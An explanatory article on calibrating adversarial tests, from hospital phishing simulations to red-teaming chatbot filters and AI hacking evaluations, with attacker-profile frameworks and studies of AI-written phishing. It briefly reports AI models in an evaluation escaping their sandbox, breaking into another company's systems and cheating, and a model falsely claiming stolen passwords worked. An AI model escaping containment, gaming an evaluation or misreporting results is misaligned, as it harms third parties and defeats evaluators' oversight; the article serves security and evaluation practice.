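# Setting fair difficulty for adversarial tests when attackers use AI

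## What makes an adversarial test hard, and what makes it fair

In an adversarial test, someone or something plays the attacker to learn how people, a defence or an AI model would fare in a real attack. Companies pay consultants to break into their networks, employers send their own staff fake scam emails, and AI developers hire people to coax forbidden answers out of chatbots. Each time, somebody has to decide how strong the stand-in attacker may be. If the attacker is too weak, a good result gives false reassurance. An attacker of unlimited strength wins every time, so the organisation learns little about which of its defences work.

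AI has made this decision harder, because convincing deception and skilled hacking have become cheap and keep getting cheaper.

### Three kinds of test

Take a hospital whose security office sends 3,000 employees an email that appears to come from the IT helpdesk, with a link to a login page that the office itself runs. Nobody on the wards knows it is a test. Phishing uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up sensitive information or letting in harmful software. The hospital's exercise is a phishing simulation, which *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* (Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues, 2022) defines as an authorised, simulated attack that measures how well staff recognise phishing emails. Here the security office plays the attacker and the employees are being tested. A harder test has a stronger attacker, one who writes better, knows what the hospital is busy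 with that week, and perhaps addresses each nurse by name.

Suppose a company is about to launch a public chatbot behind a filter, a program that reads each request and blocks those that ask for help with a crime. Before launch, the company gives six people two weeks to get the chatbot to give an answer that the filter should block. These six are a red team, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes as people authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's security. In AI work, programs now often do part of the attacking.

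The filter is a safeguard, a term that *Best Practice* (2026) uses for technical measures by which developers stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "jailbreaking" for writing prompts to get around safeguards. The filter is being tested, so a harder test again means a stronger attacker. The company could give the team two months instead of two weeks, tell them how the filter works, or give them software that tries thousands of rewordings overnight.

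The last example is a capability evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do. This one tests what a model could do for an attacker. A research institute builds a copy of a small firm's computer network, with no real users on it. It gives the model access to one machine and the task of reaching a file on a locked server. The institute uses the network only to measure the model, which plays the attacker.

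"Harder" is ambiguous in this network test because the institute controls two settings. It can make the task more difficult, say by adding another locked server on the way to the file, which makes success rarer. It can also work harder at getting the model to perform at its best, which evaluators call elicitation, and this makes success more common.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, keeps the two apart in its own cyber tests. As AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains, the institute rates each task's difficulty by the time a human expert would need for it. It timed real experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Effort is a matter of computation and software. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques:

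- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break the task into parts
- tools such as a command line or internet access
- many candidate answers, from which the tester keeps the best
- a scaffold, meaning software around the model that guides it through repeated steps
- several copies of the model that criticise one another's work.

Testing with low effort makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose the model in the invented network test reaches the file in one attempt out of ten. A tester who allows only one attempt will most likely record, accurately, that the model did not break in. But if attempts are independent, an attacker who runs the same model ten times on the same task has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting in at least once.

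Testers sometimes knowingly accept results that understate what models can do. For the tasks it uses to track progress over time, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and a simple scaffold. These limits keep old and new models comparable, but AISI states that the results understate what current models can do. On its larger simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens. The size of the shortfall varies by model and task, so there is no standard correction.

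Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for the score, so the International Network tells evaluators to keep separate tasks for tuning and for the final measurement. A model that refuses to hack anything scores zero on the network test. The institute can learn about a safeguard from that score, but almost nothing about what the model could do if someone persuaded it to comply. In the same guidance, the International Network therefore tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off.

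### Valid tests and just tests

A test is valid if it resembles the attack it stands for, and just if it treats the people tested decently. People who call a test unfair may mean that it is invalid or that it is unjust.

In measurement theory, a measurement is valid to the extent that it measures what it purports to measure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to red teaming in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They argue that an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work, has meaning only relative to a stated threat model, which specifies what counts as success, what the attackers want, and what resources and information they have. Their example of a precise but invalid measure defines a harmful answer as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus". Testers could agree on the count, but it would have nothing to do with safety.

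Resemblance to a real attack does not settle how much a result can teach, though. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts this in a formula. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a certain attack gets harmful output from an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the probability that it gets harmful output from an acceptably safe one. If the attack fails in *n* independent tries, the failures multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by

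[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

In Kaur's illustrative example, an attack succeeds with probability 0.9 against an unsafe model (*q*₁) and 0.1 against a safe one (*q*₀), so a single failed try divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If both probabilities are 0.9, a failure leaves the odds unchanged because the attack is equally likely to fail against either kind of model. If the attack is weak, with *q*₁ at 0.001 and *q*₀ at 0.0005, one failure barely changes the odds.

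"As strong as possible" is a bad rule for anyone who wants to tell a good defence from a poor one. The International Network likewise says that tests that are too easy or too hard are of no use for comparing models. A test that nearly everyone fails can still be useful for other purposes. A hospital that only wants to know whether a determined criminal would get in can learn this from an email that fools almost all its staff, but it can't use that email to find out which departments are more careful.

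Fairness is mostly a concern when the test is run on people. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of phishing training inside a company, lists the harms its experimenters had to consider: interrupted work, discomfort and embarrassment for those who fall for the message, and a possible loss of trust in the employer. Rizzoni and colleagues add that staff may fear dismissal, or stop answering genuine official mail in case it is another test. Treating staff more considerately would remove only some of these harms. Both works defend not telling staff about the test beforehand, because people who expect a test behave differently. A valid phishing simulation therefore requires some deception, though how much is disputed.

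An easy test can be fair to employees and harm no one, but it doesn't show how they would handle a competent criminal. *Crafting Better Phishing Simulations*, from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, describes organisations that still send test emails in the style of a decade ago, with clumsy formatting and many grammatical errors. Employees pass easily, and management takes the low click rate (the share of recipients who follow the link) as proof that the workforce is vigilant.

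In December 2019, the Italian hospital that Rizzoni and colleagues studied sent about half its staff a simulated phishing email that promised a Christmas bonus to those who clicked. Criminals have good reason to make false promises of money. But there was no bonus, some employees complained to their unions, and the unions got management to stop the campaign. The unions also doubted that phishers typically work this way, so they disputed the test's validity as well as its decency. Even if they were wrong about phishers, the complaint about decency stands, because the staff's own employer had given them false hope.

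A test of software can wrong people who took no part in it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in one of the company's internal hacking evaluations escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

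### What AI help changes for an attacker

A criminal who wants to steal from a small business by email might spend $50 worth of somebody's time on each tailored message and succeed once in fifty tries. Each success then costs $2,500, so the criminal will only bother with victims worth more than that. If AI cuts the cost to 50 cents a message, the threshold falls to $25. These numbers are invented, but *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), a paper on the risks to smaller companies, warns of the same mechanism. A firm no longer has to be a valuable target on its own, because an automated campaign can attack it along with thousands of others.

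Personalisation used to take the most work, because an attacker had to read the victim's website, job advertisements and list of suppliers to find a plausible reason for writing. AI agents can now do that reading. According to the same paper, AI also improves the language, adapts it to the country, and varies the message across a campaign. Better language removes the bad grammar that many people had learned to look for as a warning sign. Variation weakens another defence, since a colleague's warning about one message may not help much against a different-looking one.

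When attempts take little effort, an attacker can also learn from failure. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a phishing kit that tests its emails against spam filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they get through. As with the ten attempts on the invented network, a method that seldom works can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep repeating it.

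The attacker's skill also matters. In an April 2026 open letter that Computer Weekly reported, the UK technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote that AI models were becoming able to do work that "previously required rare expertise", such as finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. CSIS describes each attacker as standing on a ladder of expertise, money, equipment and access, with a gate some way up where the harmful act becomes possible. AI adds rungs to the ladder, but a novice and a state agency start at different heights, so the same model may get one attacker through the gate, leave another well short, or make no difference to one who was already through.

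In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expected in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that AI would raise the volume and impact of intrusions mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It expected novices to gain too, though from a low base. The familiar types of test therefore still apply, but the attackers in them are now too weak.

### Why "as hard as the real thing" keeps moving

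The obvious rule is to make the test as hard as a real attack. NIST includes this rule in its definition of a *red team exercise*, which it describes as an exercise "reflecting real-world conditions". The rule works well as long as those conditions change little for a few years.

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint statement by the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warns that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. In 2025, an NCSC assessment judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected that skilled people would have to stay involved. Fourteen months later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which AI models had exploited a previously unknown flaw, given themselves wider privileges and moved from system to system. That happened inside a leading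 laboratory, and it doesn't show that ordinary criminals can do the same. But a test designer who had used the 2025 assessment to rule out such an attacker would have been relying on outdated information. AISI has also found that a later version of the same model can change its estimates, so a model's name is not a fixed reference point.

Updating the test also creates problems. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a scenario in which a European university has run three phishing campaigns on its staff. Awareness has gone up, but the administration thinks the emails were too simple to represent the attacks the university actually receives, so staff next receive personalised emails written by a language model. A substantial number fall for them. The change may well make the test more valid, but it breaks the comparison with the earlier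 campaigns, because a rise in clicks could come from better emails or less careful staff. It also puts more people through the embarrassment of being fooled.

Real attacks vary. Crude mass mailings still arrive alongside personalised ones, and a hospital may face a bored teenager with a chatbot in the same week as a professional gang. A designer who wants a realistic test has to choose which attacker to imitate and write a dated description of it, which security people call an attacker profile.

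## Describing the attacker before designing the test

Suppose two security officers at the hospital disagree about a test email that addresses a nurse by name and mentions a rota change that took effect on Monday. One thinks it is unfairly hard because she is comparing it with the mass mailings that arrive every day. The other thinks it is rather easy because he is imagining a gang that could spend a week reading the ward's social media accounts. They are picturing different attackers, and they can't settle the argument until somebody writes down which attacker the email represents.

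An evaluator can count a hacking task as solved if the AI model succeeds at least once in five attempts, or at least once in a hundred. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) asks which better reflects the time and money an attacker can sustain. A hundred attempts may be far too many for a teenager with a free account and too few for an intelligence agency. Zhang calls realism "an actor-relative property" and warns that two laboratories may believe they are measuring the same risk when they have assumed different attackers.

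### Six attributes of an attacker

In a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, Zhang proposes a standard form for attacker profiles. The form covers the misuse of AI for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has six attributes, each with four or five tiers, and a complete profile gives a tier or range of tiers for every attribute.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
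|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | prompts an existing chatbot; runs a model independently; builds automated workflows around models; alters a model's parameters; does what the field thought impossible |
| Prior domain knowledge (of hacking, biology and so on, without AI) | none; knows the concepts and can follow a protocol; has some specific expertise; works and troubleshoots alone; has intuitive mastery |
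| Organisational capacity | one to four people; 4 to 12 under an informal leader; 12 to 30 with defined roles; 30 to 100 under central command; 100 or more with institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure | publicly available resources; restricted resources that somebody else controls; purpose-built resources of the attacker's own; large, lasting facilities |
| Financial capacity | under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
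| Time horizon | under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

The first two rows are separate because a veteran hacker may never have run a language model, and a machine-learning engineer may never have broken into a network.

Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have spent. In a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001, cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which puts them in the third tier. The time tiers have weaker support. For physical attacks, Zhang used records of how long terrorists prepared. For hacking, Zhang used the time intruders spent inside a network before defenders detected them, a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that preparation and time inside the network are different phases of an operation. An intruder detected after two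 weeks may have spent months preparing.

Each attribute of the attacker affects a choice the tester makes. The tester should try prompts if the attacker can only write prompts, and should train the model further if the attacker can alter its parameters. If the attacker already knows how to do some of the steps, the tester can supply those steps as hints, so that the model doesn't fail at something the attacker wouldn't have asked it to do. If the attacker is a larger organisation, the tester should run several sessions with the work divided among several people.

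Zhang gives two example profiles. One is a gang of five who know AI tools better than they know their targets, with rented infrastructure, a moderate budget and at most a week. The other is a lone microbiology graduate with access to a university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months. "Moderately capable" would describe both, but they call for different tests. For the gang, Zhang would test whether the model speeds up research on targets. For the graduate, the test should measure help with planning, and participants should have real expertise.

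These examples also show how much judgement the tiers require. Zhang puts the graduate in the second tier for technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own models. But the graduate is described as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, and so belongs in the first tier. The gang rents its infrastructure but is placed in a tier for attackers who own and control theirs. The capstone is a literature review and doesn't test the form, so it gives no evidence of how often two evaluators would fill it in the same way. The form's main practical merit is that an empty row is easy to notice. Zhang wants developers to complete it before they run a test, much as medical researchers register their trial plans, so that nobody can pick an attacker afterwards to suit the result.

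### How AI developers describe attackers

Zhang also copied out every description of an attacker in the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published by April 2026. Magic, a company that builds coding models, gives the most exact one, a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computation. Amazon describes a "moderately skilled actor", who could be someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking, but specifies no budget or deadline.

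Other descriptions are much less specific. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" in its policy on chemical, biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI mentions "professional hackers". Neither phrase specifies how many people, days or dollars the attacker has. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either area.

Several of the same policies commit developers to realistic tests. OpenAI aims for its tests to approximate the high end of what attackers would get out of its models, and Microsoft wants testers to account for the resources available to the relevant actors. An outsider can't check whether a test met either standard without knowing who those actors are.

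Companies' safety policies are vague about more than attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The scores cover documents, not practice, so a company may well have a detailed attacker profile that it has not published.

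DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not made this kind of disclosure, according to Zhang. Both release open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. A developer can't recall such a model or monitor how people use it, so it has to consider attackers before the release.

### Five tiers on a single scale

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, ranks attackers on one scale instead of six. It consulted security experts to develop the scale for companies that want to stop thieves from copying an AI model's parameters. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definitions to the theft of research know-how.

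| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one, with limited professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | one, broadly capable in security | several weeks | up to $10,000 | individual professional hackers |
| 3 | ten experienced professionals, or an insider | several months | up to $1 million | well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
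| 4 | 100, from a variety of professions | a year | up to $10 million | many state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | the top priorities of the most capable states |

The single scale is quicker to use, because a red team assigned "tier 3" knows roughly how many people to hire and for how long. But it can't represent an uneven attacker such as Zhang's graduate, who has knowledge and time but no money. The insider in tier 3 is an awkward case for the same reason. RAND put insiders together with ten-person gangs because a company has to invest about as much to keep out either. That suits someone planning defences, but a red team needs to know which of the two it is playing, since an insider starts with a staff pass and a gang starts outside the building.

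Each budget covers one operation and excludes earlier investment. A tier 2 attacker already owns some hacking infrastructure, and RAND warns that for established attackers, especially states, one more attack costs far less than building the tools from scratch. A consultant who starts with $10,000 and no infrastructure is therefore weaker than the tier 2 criminal.

AI help complicates the scale further. The definitions don't mention AI, but they classify an operation by the team whose work it is "comparable to", whoever carries it out. An amateur who can do with AI what a professional could do alone in several weeks therefore belongs in tier 2. Assigning tiers by the attacker's experience would put that amateur a tier too low.

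### Who chooses the attacker

Before a European bank is tested under TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018, a threat-intelligence provider studies the bank and reports which criminals or states would plausibly attack it, and how. A red team then acts out scenarios from that report against the bank's live systems, without most of the staff knowing. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires threat-led tests at financial firms that the authorities select, normally at least once every three years.

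Since the late 1970s, US nuclear power plants have had to be able to defend themselves against an attacker described in an official profile. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes part of the profile in a binding rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), but keeps secret the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of their vehicle bomb. In mock assaults, the attacking team may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the profile. After September 11, the NRC defined a stronger attacker, which it imposed in April 2003. Critics suspected that the NRC had limited this attacker's strength to what the plants' guards could defeat.

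The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes how the NRC's threat analysts drafted a profile from intelligence about terrorist attacks around the world and, in January 2003, sent it to the industry and other parties for comment. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons, and to the assumption that a violent insider might help. Some of its objections were about likelihood and others about cost. It wrote that defending against one weapon would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards.

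The analysts then cut the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped several weapons, though they kept the insider. The commissioners removed two more weapons, although the analysts had evidence for both. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos.

In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO), called this inappropriate influence by the industry. The audit gives the critics some support. The Department of Energy runs similar sites and worked from similar intelligence, yet its profile included weapons that the NRC left out. The consumer group Public Citizen went further and argued in court that the NRC should not define the threat by what private guards can reasonably be expected to stop.

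The NRC told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. It also openly defended the limit, and Nuclear Engineering International quoted it describing the 2003 profile as "the largest reasonable threat" for a private security force. Since 1967 the NRC's regulations had left attacks by an "enemy of the United States" to the government, and it relied on airports and airlines to prevent attacks from the air. This position has considerable merit, because a company's guards aren't an army and no plant could pass without some limit on the attacker.

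GAO found the process generally logical and accepted that the commissioners could consider what was reasonable to ask of private guards. But it criticized the NRC for having the same analysts assess the terrorist threat and hear the industry's objections. GAO said this created the appearance of influence, though it did not conclude that the industry had dictated the result. It also objected that the commissioners had no written criteria for "reasonable". It recommended assigning the two tasks to separate staff and setting explicit criteria. NRC officials said they had since changed the process to separate the tasks, but objected that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

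In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected the challenge to the NRC's exclusion of air attacks (ELR, *Public Citizen v. NRC*, 2009). The ruling made the exclusion lawful, but it isn't evidence of how likely an air attack is.

Past attacks alone don't determine the level either. Some members of the public wanted the profile to include 19 attackers, the number who took part on September 11. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that one official report treated that day as four separate hijackings, but conceded that the FBI had counted it as a single act by four coordinated teams.

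Much of the quarrel arose because one document both described what terrorists might bring and set how much of that a private company had to stop. GAO's remedy of separating the two works for any adversarial test. Suppose a company leaves cloned-voice phone calls out of its test because its staff would have no defence against them. It should record the omission as a known gap in its defences. If it writes only that the simulated attacker doesn't clone voices, the next reader will conclude that real criminals don't either.

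The NRC also found a way to test beyond the official level without failing every plant. A plant that clearly defeats the first two mock attacks can volunteer for another against an attacker stronger than the profile.

### What attackers have done with AI

Much of the public evidence about how attackers use AI comes from the companies whose models they abuse. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a data theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. That November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation against about thirty targets, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions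 succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malicious programs that query a language model while they run, for instance to generate commands. One was still experimental, but Google had seen Russian state hackers use another against Ukraine.

The extortion case matters most for writing an attacker profile, because it shows that headcount has become a poor guide to how many victims an attacker can handle. The espionage case supports giving a state attacker an AI agent that does most of the routine work but makes mistakes. Neither case shows how common such attackers are, because a company sees only the misuse of its own services and can't report on a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

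A profile can also focus too much on the attacker's AI. Suppose thieves spend months preparing to rob a company, hold sham job interviews with its staff, and finally hijack an AI tool that the company runs. Only the last step is new, and it relies on the company's AI, so the thieves need none of their own. A red team with the best available model but no copy of the company's tool would miss that step.

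### From a profile to a test budget

A profile close to RAND's second tier might read "one skilled criminal, four weeks, $10,000". The designer still has to convert this into numbers of messages, attempts and tokens. In the example below, the token price comes from a source, and the 100 million tokens per attempt match AISI's limit for its larger simulated networks. The other figures are invented, and a real designer would have to justify them.

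Four weeks contain 20 working days. The criminal needs half of them to prepare and to deal with victims who respond, which leaves 80 hours for sending messages. An AI model researches each recipient and drafts the message, and the criminal spends two minutes checking it, so 80 hours is enough for 2,400 messages.

The criminal spends $4,000 of the $10,000 on servers, web addresses and stolen data, and the other $6,000 on AI. Zhang gives the April 2026 price of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, as $3 per million output tokens. At that price, $6,000 buys 2 billion tokens. If each message takes 50,000 tokens, the 2,400 messages use 120 million tokens, which cost $360.

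The criminal uses the remaining 1.88 billion tokens to try to break into the company's network. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that is enough for 18 attempts. A model that processes 1,000 tokens a second takes about 28 hours per attempt, so 18 attempts in a row take 21 days. They fit into four weeks because the software also runs at night and at weekends.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

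| Change | Messages | Break-in attempts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2,400 | 18 |
| eight weeks instead of four | 4,800 | 17 |
| $3,000 for AI instead of $6,000 | 2,400 | 8 |
| $15 per million tokens instead of $3 | 2,400 | 2 |
| an hour of the criminal's time per message instead of two minutes | 80 | 19 |
| 2.5 million tokens per attempt instead of 100 million | 2,400 | 752 |

Doubling the time or halving the AI budget changes the result by a factor of about two. The number of messages varies thirtyfold with the minutes assumed per message, and the number of attempts varies about fortyfold with the tokens assumed per attempt. The profile "one skilled criminal, four weeks, $10,000" doesn't include the minutes or the tokens, so two designers could build very different tests from it. In the hospital with 3,000 employees, one would send personalised emails to most of the staff and the other to a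 couple of wards.

The 752 short attempts aren't forty times as useful to the attacker as the 18 long ones, because a model that runs out of tokens halfway through a long task can't finish it. Token prices matter because they limit how often the attacker can try again. If each long attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes 18 attempts has about an 85% chance of at least one success, compared with 19% for an attacker who makes two.

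On a live network, detection may stop an attacker before the money runs out. Defenders who notice the second attempt can lock the attacker out with most of the tokens unspent, so the designer also has to state how many times the attacker can fail.

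## Estimating how much AI strengthens a phishing attacker

The example budget did not specify how many recipients would click on the criminal's emails. Since 2023, researchers and security companies have sent AI-written phishing emails to tens of thousands of people and counted the clicks, so a designer can start from their measurements.

### AI as a writer of ordinary phishing emails

The simplest way for an attacker to use a language model is to write better mass emails. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 9,129 employees of a large US public university. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. The researchers then lightly edited the professional's versions so that each pair matched in sender, subject and urgency. The university's security team made the emails appear to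 come from internal accounts, as an attacker could after taking over a colleague's mailbox.

When an email appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor, 21.3% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's version and 21.7% on the professional's. For a job offer from an unknown colleague, the rates were 4.8% and 4.5%. Only an email about glasses for a coming solar eclipse showed a clear difference in clicks, with 10.3% for GPT-4 and 6.7% for the professional. GPT-4 and the professional each wrote only one email per topic, so this difference may be due to GPT-4 having written one good email about an eclipse.

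The lure (the story and content that give the recipient a reason to act) and the apparent sender mattered far more than who wrote the email, together changing the click rate more than fourfold. A designer can therefore assume that AI lets a poor writer match a professional one. But AI doesn't give an attacker access to a supervisor's mailbox, so a test that uses one should list that access as a separate advantage in the attacker profile.

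### Automatic personalisation at a German university

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient using facts about that person. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) automated spear phishing and tested it on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German technical university.

Given only an email address, their software searched the web for it and downloaded the first five results. Language models then picked out facts about the person, condensed them into a profile, chose a plausible sender such as a conference organiser, and wrote the email. The models were open-weight and small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

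The search found public information about 4,010 employees. The team sent AI-personalised emails to 3,310 of them. Another 100 received emails from a senior security researcher, who had five minutes to read up on each person and two minutes to write. The remaining 600 received one of two generic emails, a password-reset message adapted from the university's earlier training or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o. The 3,731 employees without public information also received one of the generic emails.

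| Email | Clicks among employees with public information | Clicks among employees without it |
|---|---|---|
| personalised by AI | 330 of 3,177 delivered (10.4%) | none sent |
| personalised by the expert | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | none sent |
| generic, written by AI | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) |
| generic, written by a person | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

Czybik and colleagues report click rates of 10.0% for AI-personalised emails and 3.9% for generic ones, and conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate. They divide clicks by emails sent for the first figure but by emails delivered for the second; using emails delivered for both raises the 10.0% to 10.4%. The larger problem is that 85% of the generic emails went to employees with no public information about them, who clicked less often. Among employees with public information, the two generic emails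 together had a click rate of 5.9%. Compared with that rate, personalisation nearly doubled the click rate, by a factor of about 1.8 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 2.5).

Even this figure measures more than personalisation, because the two sets of emails also used different stories. The personalised emails mostly offered conference invitations, collaborations and seminars, while the generic ones offered a password reset and a survey. Given Bethany and colleagues' results, the change of story probably had some effect.

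The expert did much better than the software. With 99 delivered emails, the confidence interval for the expert's click rate is about 17% to 34%, well above the software's rate. But all of those emails came from one person, and another expert might have done better or worse.

Czybik and colleagues regard their AI result as a lower bound, with good reason. The university trains its employees regularly, and a week before the first phishing email it told them that an exercise was coming and that they should delete suspicious messages. The models used were weak by the standards of the time, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small trial with volunteers. But the result isn't a lower bound for every workplace, because academics often get emails from strangers about conferences, and a similar email might look odd to a ward nurse.

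### Why another experiment got 54%

In February 2026, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported much higher click rates in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They divided 101 volunteers into four groups of about 25. An ordinary scam email got clicks from 12% of its group, and an email by human experts got clicks from 54%. Fully automated AI emails also got 54%, and AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes improved got 56%.

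The volunteers had signed up through flyers and emails around universities for a $5 gift card or donation. They expected "targeted marketing emails" and had no warning about phishing, whereas the Braunschweig employees knew phishing emails were coming. This difference probably explains much of the gap, because even the ordinary scam email got about three times the click rate of Braunschweig's password-reset message.

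The AI attacker also had an easier task. Volunteers had stated their university and field when they signed up, which helped the software find the right person. It collected accurate and sufficient information in 88% of cases. The software used GPT-4o for research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing, both much stronger than the small models at Braunschweig. Many of the lures concerned research, and the recipients had just volunteered for a research project.

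The tie between AI and human experts is weaker evidence of equal ability than it appears. The experts sent their whole group the same email about a research collaboration, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. At Braunschweig, the human expert also wrote individual emails. Heiding and colleagues also made a formatting error that turned much of the text into a link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked. The expert emails drew clicks from 13 of 24 people, so their true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%.

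Because many things differed between the tests, nobody can calculate how much of the gap came from the recipients and how much from the AI. A designer therefore can't apply either the 10% or the 54% to another organisation. Czybik and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which generic AI-written emails reached rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies.

### When personal details help

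The software at Braunschweig did worst against the people with the most information online. The third of recipients with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of its emails, compared with 12.7% and 12.1% for the other two thirds. Czybik and colleagues suggest that with more material the models paraphrased and drifted off topic, which made the emails vaguer, but they measured only small differences in this drift. General wariness doesn't seem to explain the drop, because this group clicked on the generic emails about as often as everyone else. People with long profiles may also receive so many real conference invitations that one more doesn't tempt them.

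Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, varied the amount of detail deliberately. They recruited 180 US workers, who supplied facts about their own jobs. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each, two at every level of detail:

| Information given to GPT-4o | Average convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| workplace only | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
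| plus job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| plus a coworker's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Convincingness rose by an average of 2.40 points per level, a modest gain on a 100-point scale, and the clearest difference was between the first and last levels. The participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, so their answers are stated intentions, and the percentages don't predict clicks in a real inbox. The ranking of the levels is more useful, and it agrees with *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), in which participants rated AI-written emails as less suspicious the more personalised they were.

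Details could also make an email less convincing. When participants explained their judgements, a third of their comments about personal relevance were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One email asked a participant who never writes lesson plans to bring some. Participants had supplied all the facts that GPT-4o received, so these mistakes arose when it added details of its own. A real attacker who relies on web searches will also get some of the underlying facts wrong.

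Adding true details from personnel files makes a phishing test harder in a way that an outside attacker may be unable to match. A realistic AI attacker sometimes makes mistakes, so a red team that corrects every mistake is simulating a better-informed attacker.

### AI against professional red teams

Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, has compared AI with its red team several times. In 2023 it sent four pairs of test emails to 53,127 people in more than 100 countries, according to Security Magazine. The human-written emails had a click rate of 4.2%, compared with 2.9% for ChatGPT's. IBM found a similar gap that year, with click rates of 14% for human-written emails and 11% for AI-written ones, SecurityWeek reported.

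By March 2025, AI had overtaken the red team. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) gives click rates of 2.78% for AI and 2.25% for the red team. Hoxhunt describes AI as 24% more effective, which is correct as a ratio, but the absolute difference is about one extra click per 190 emails.

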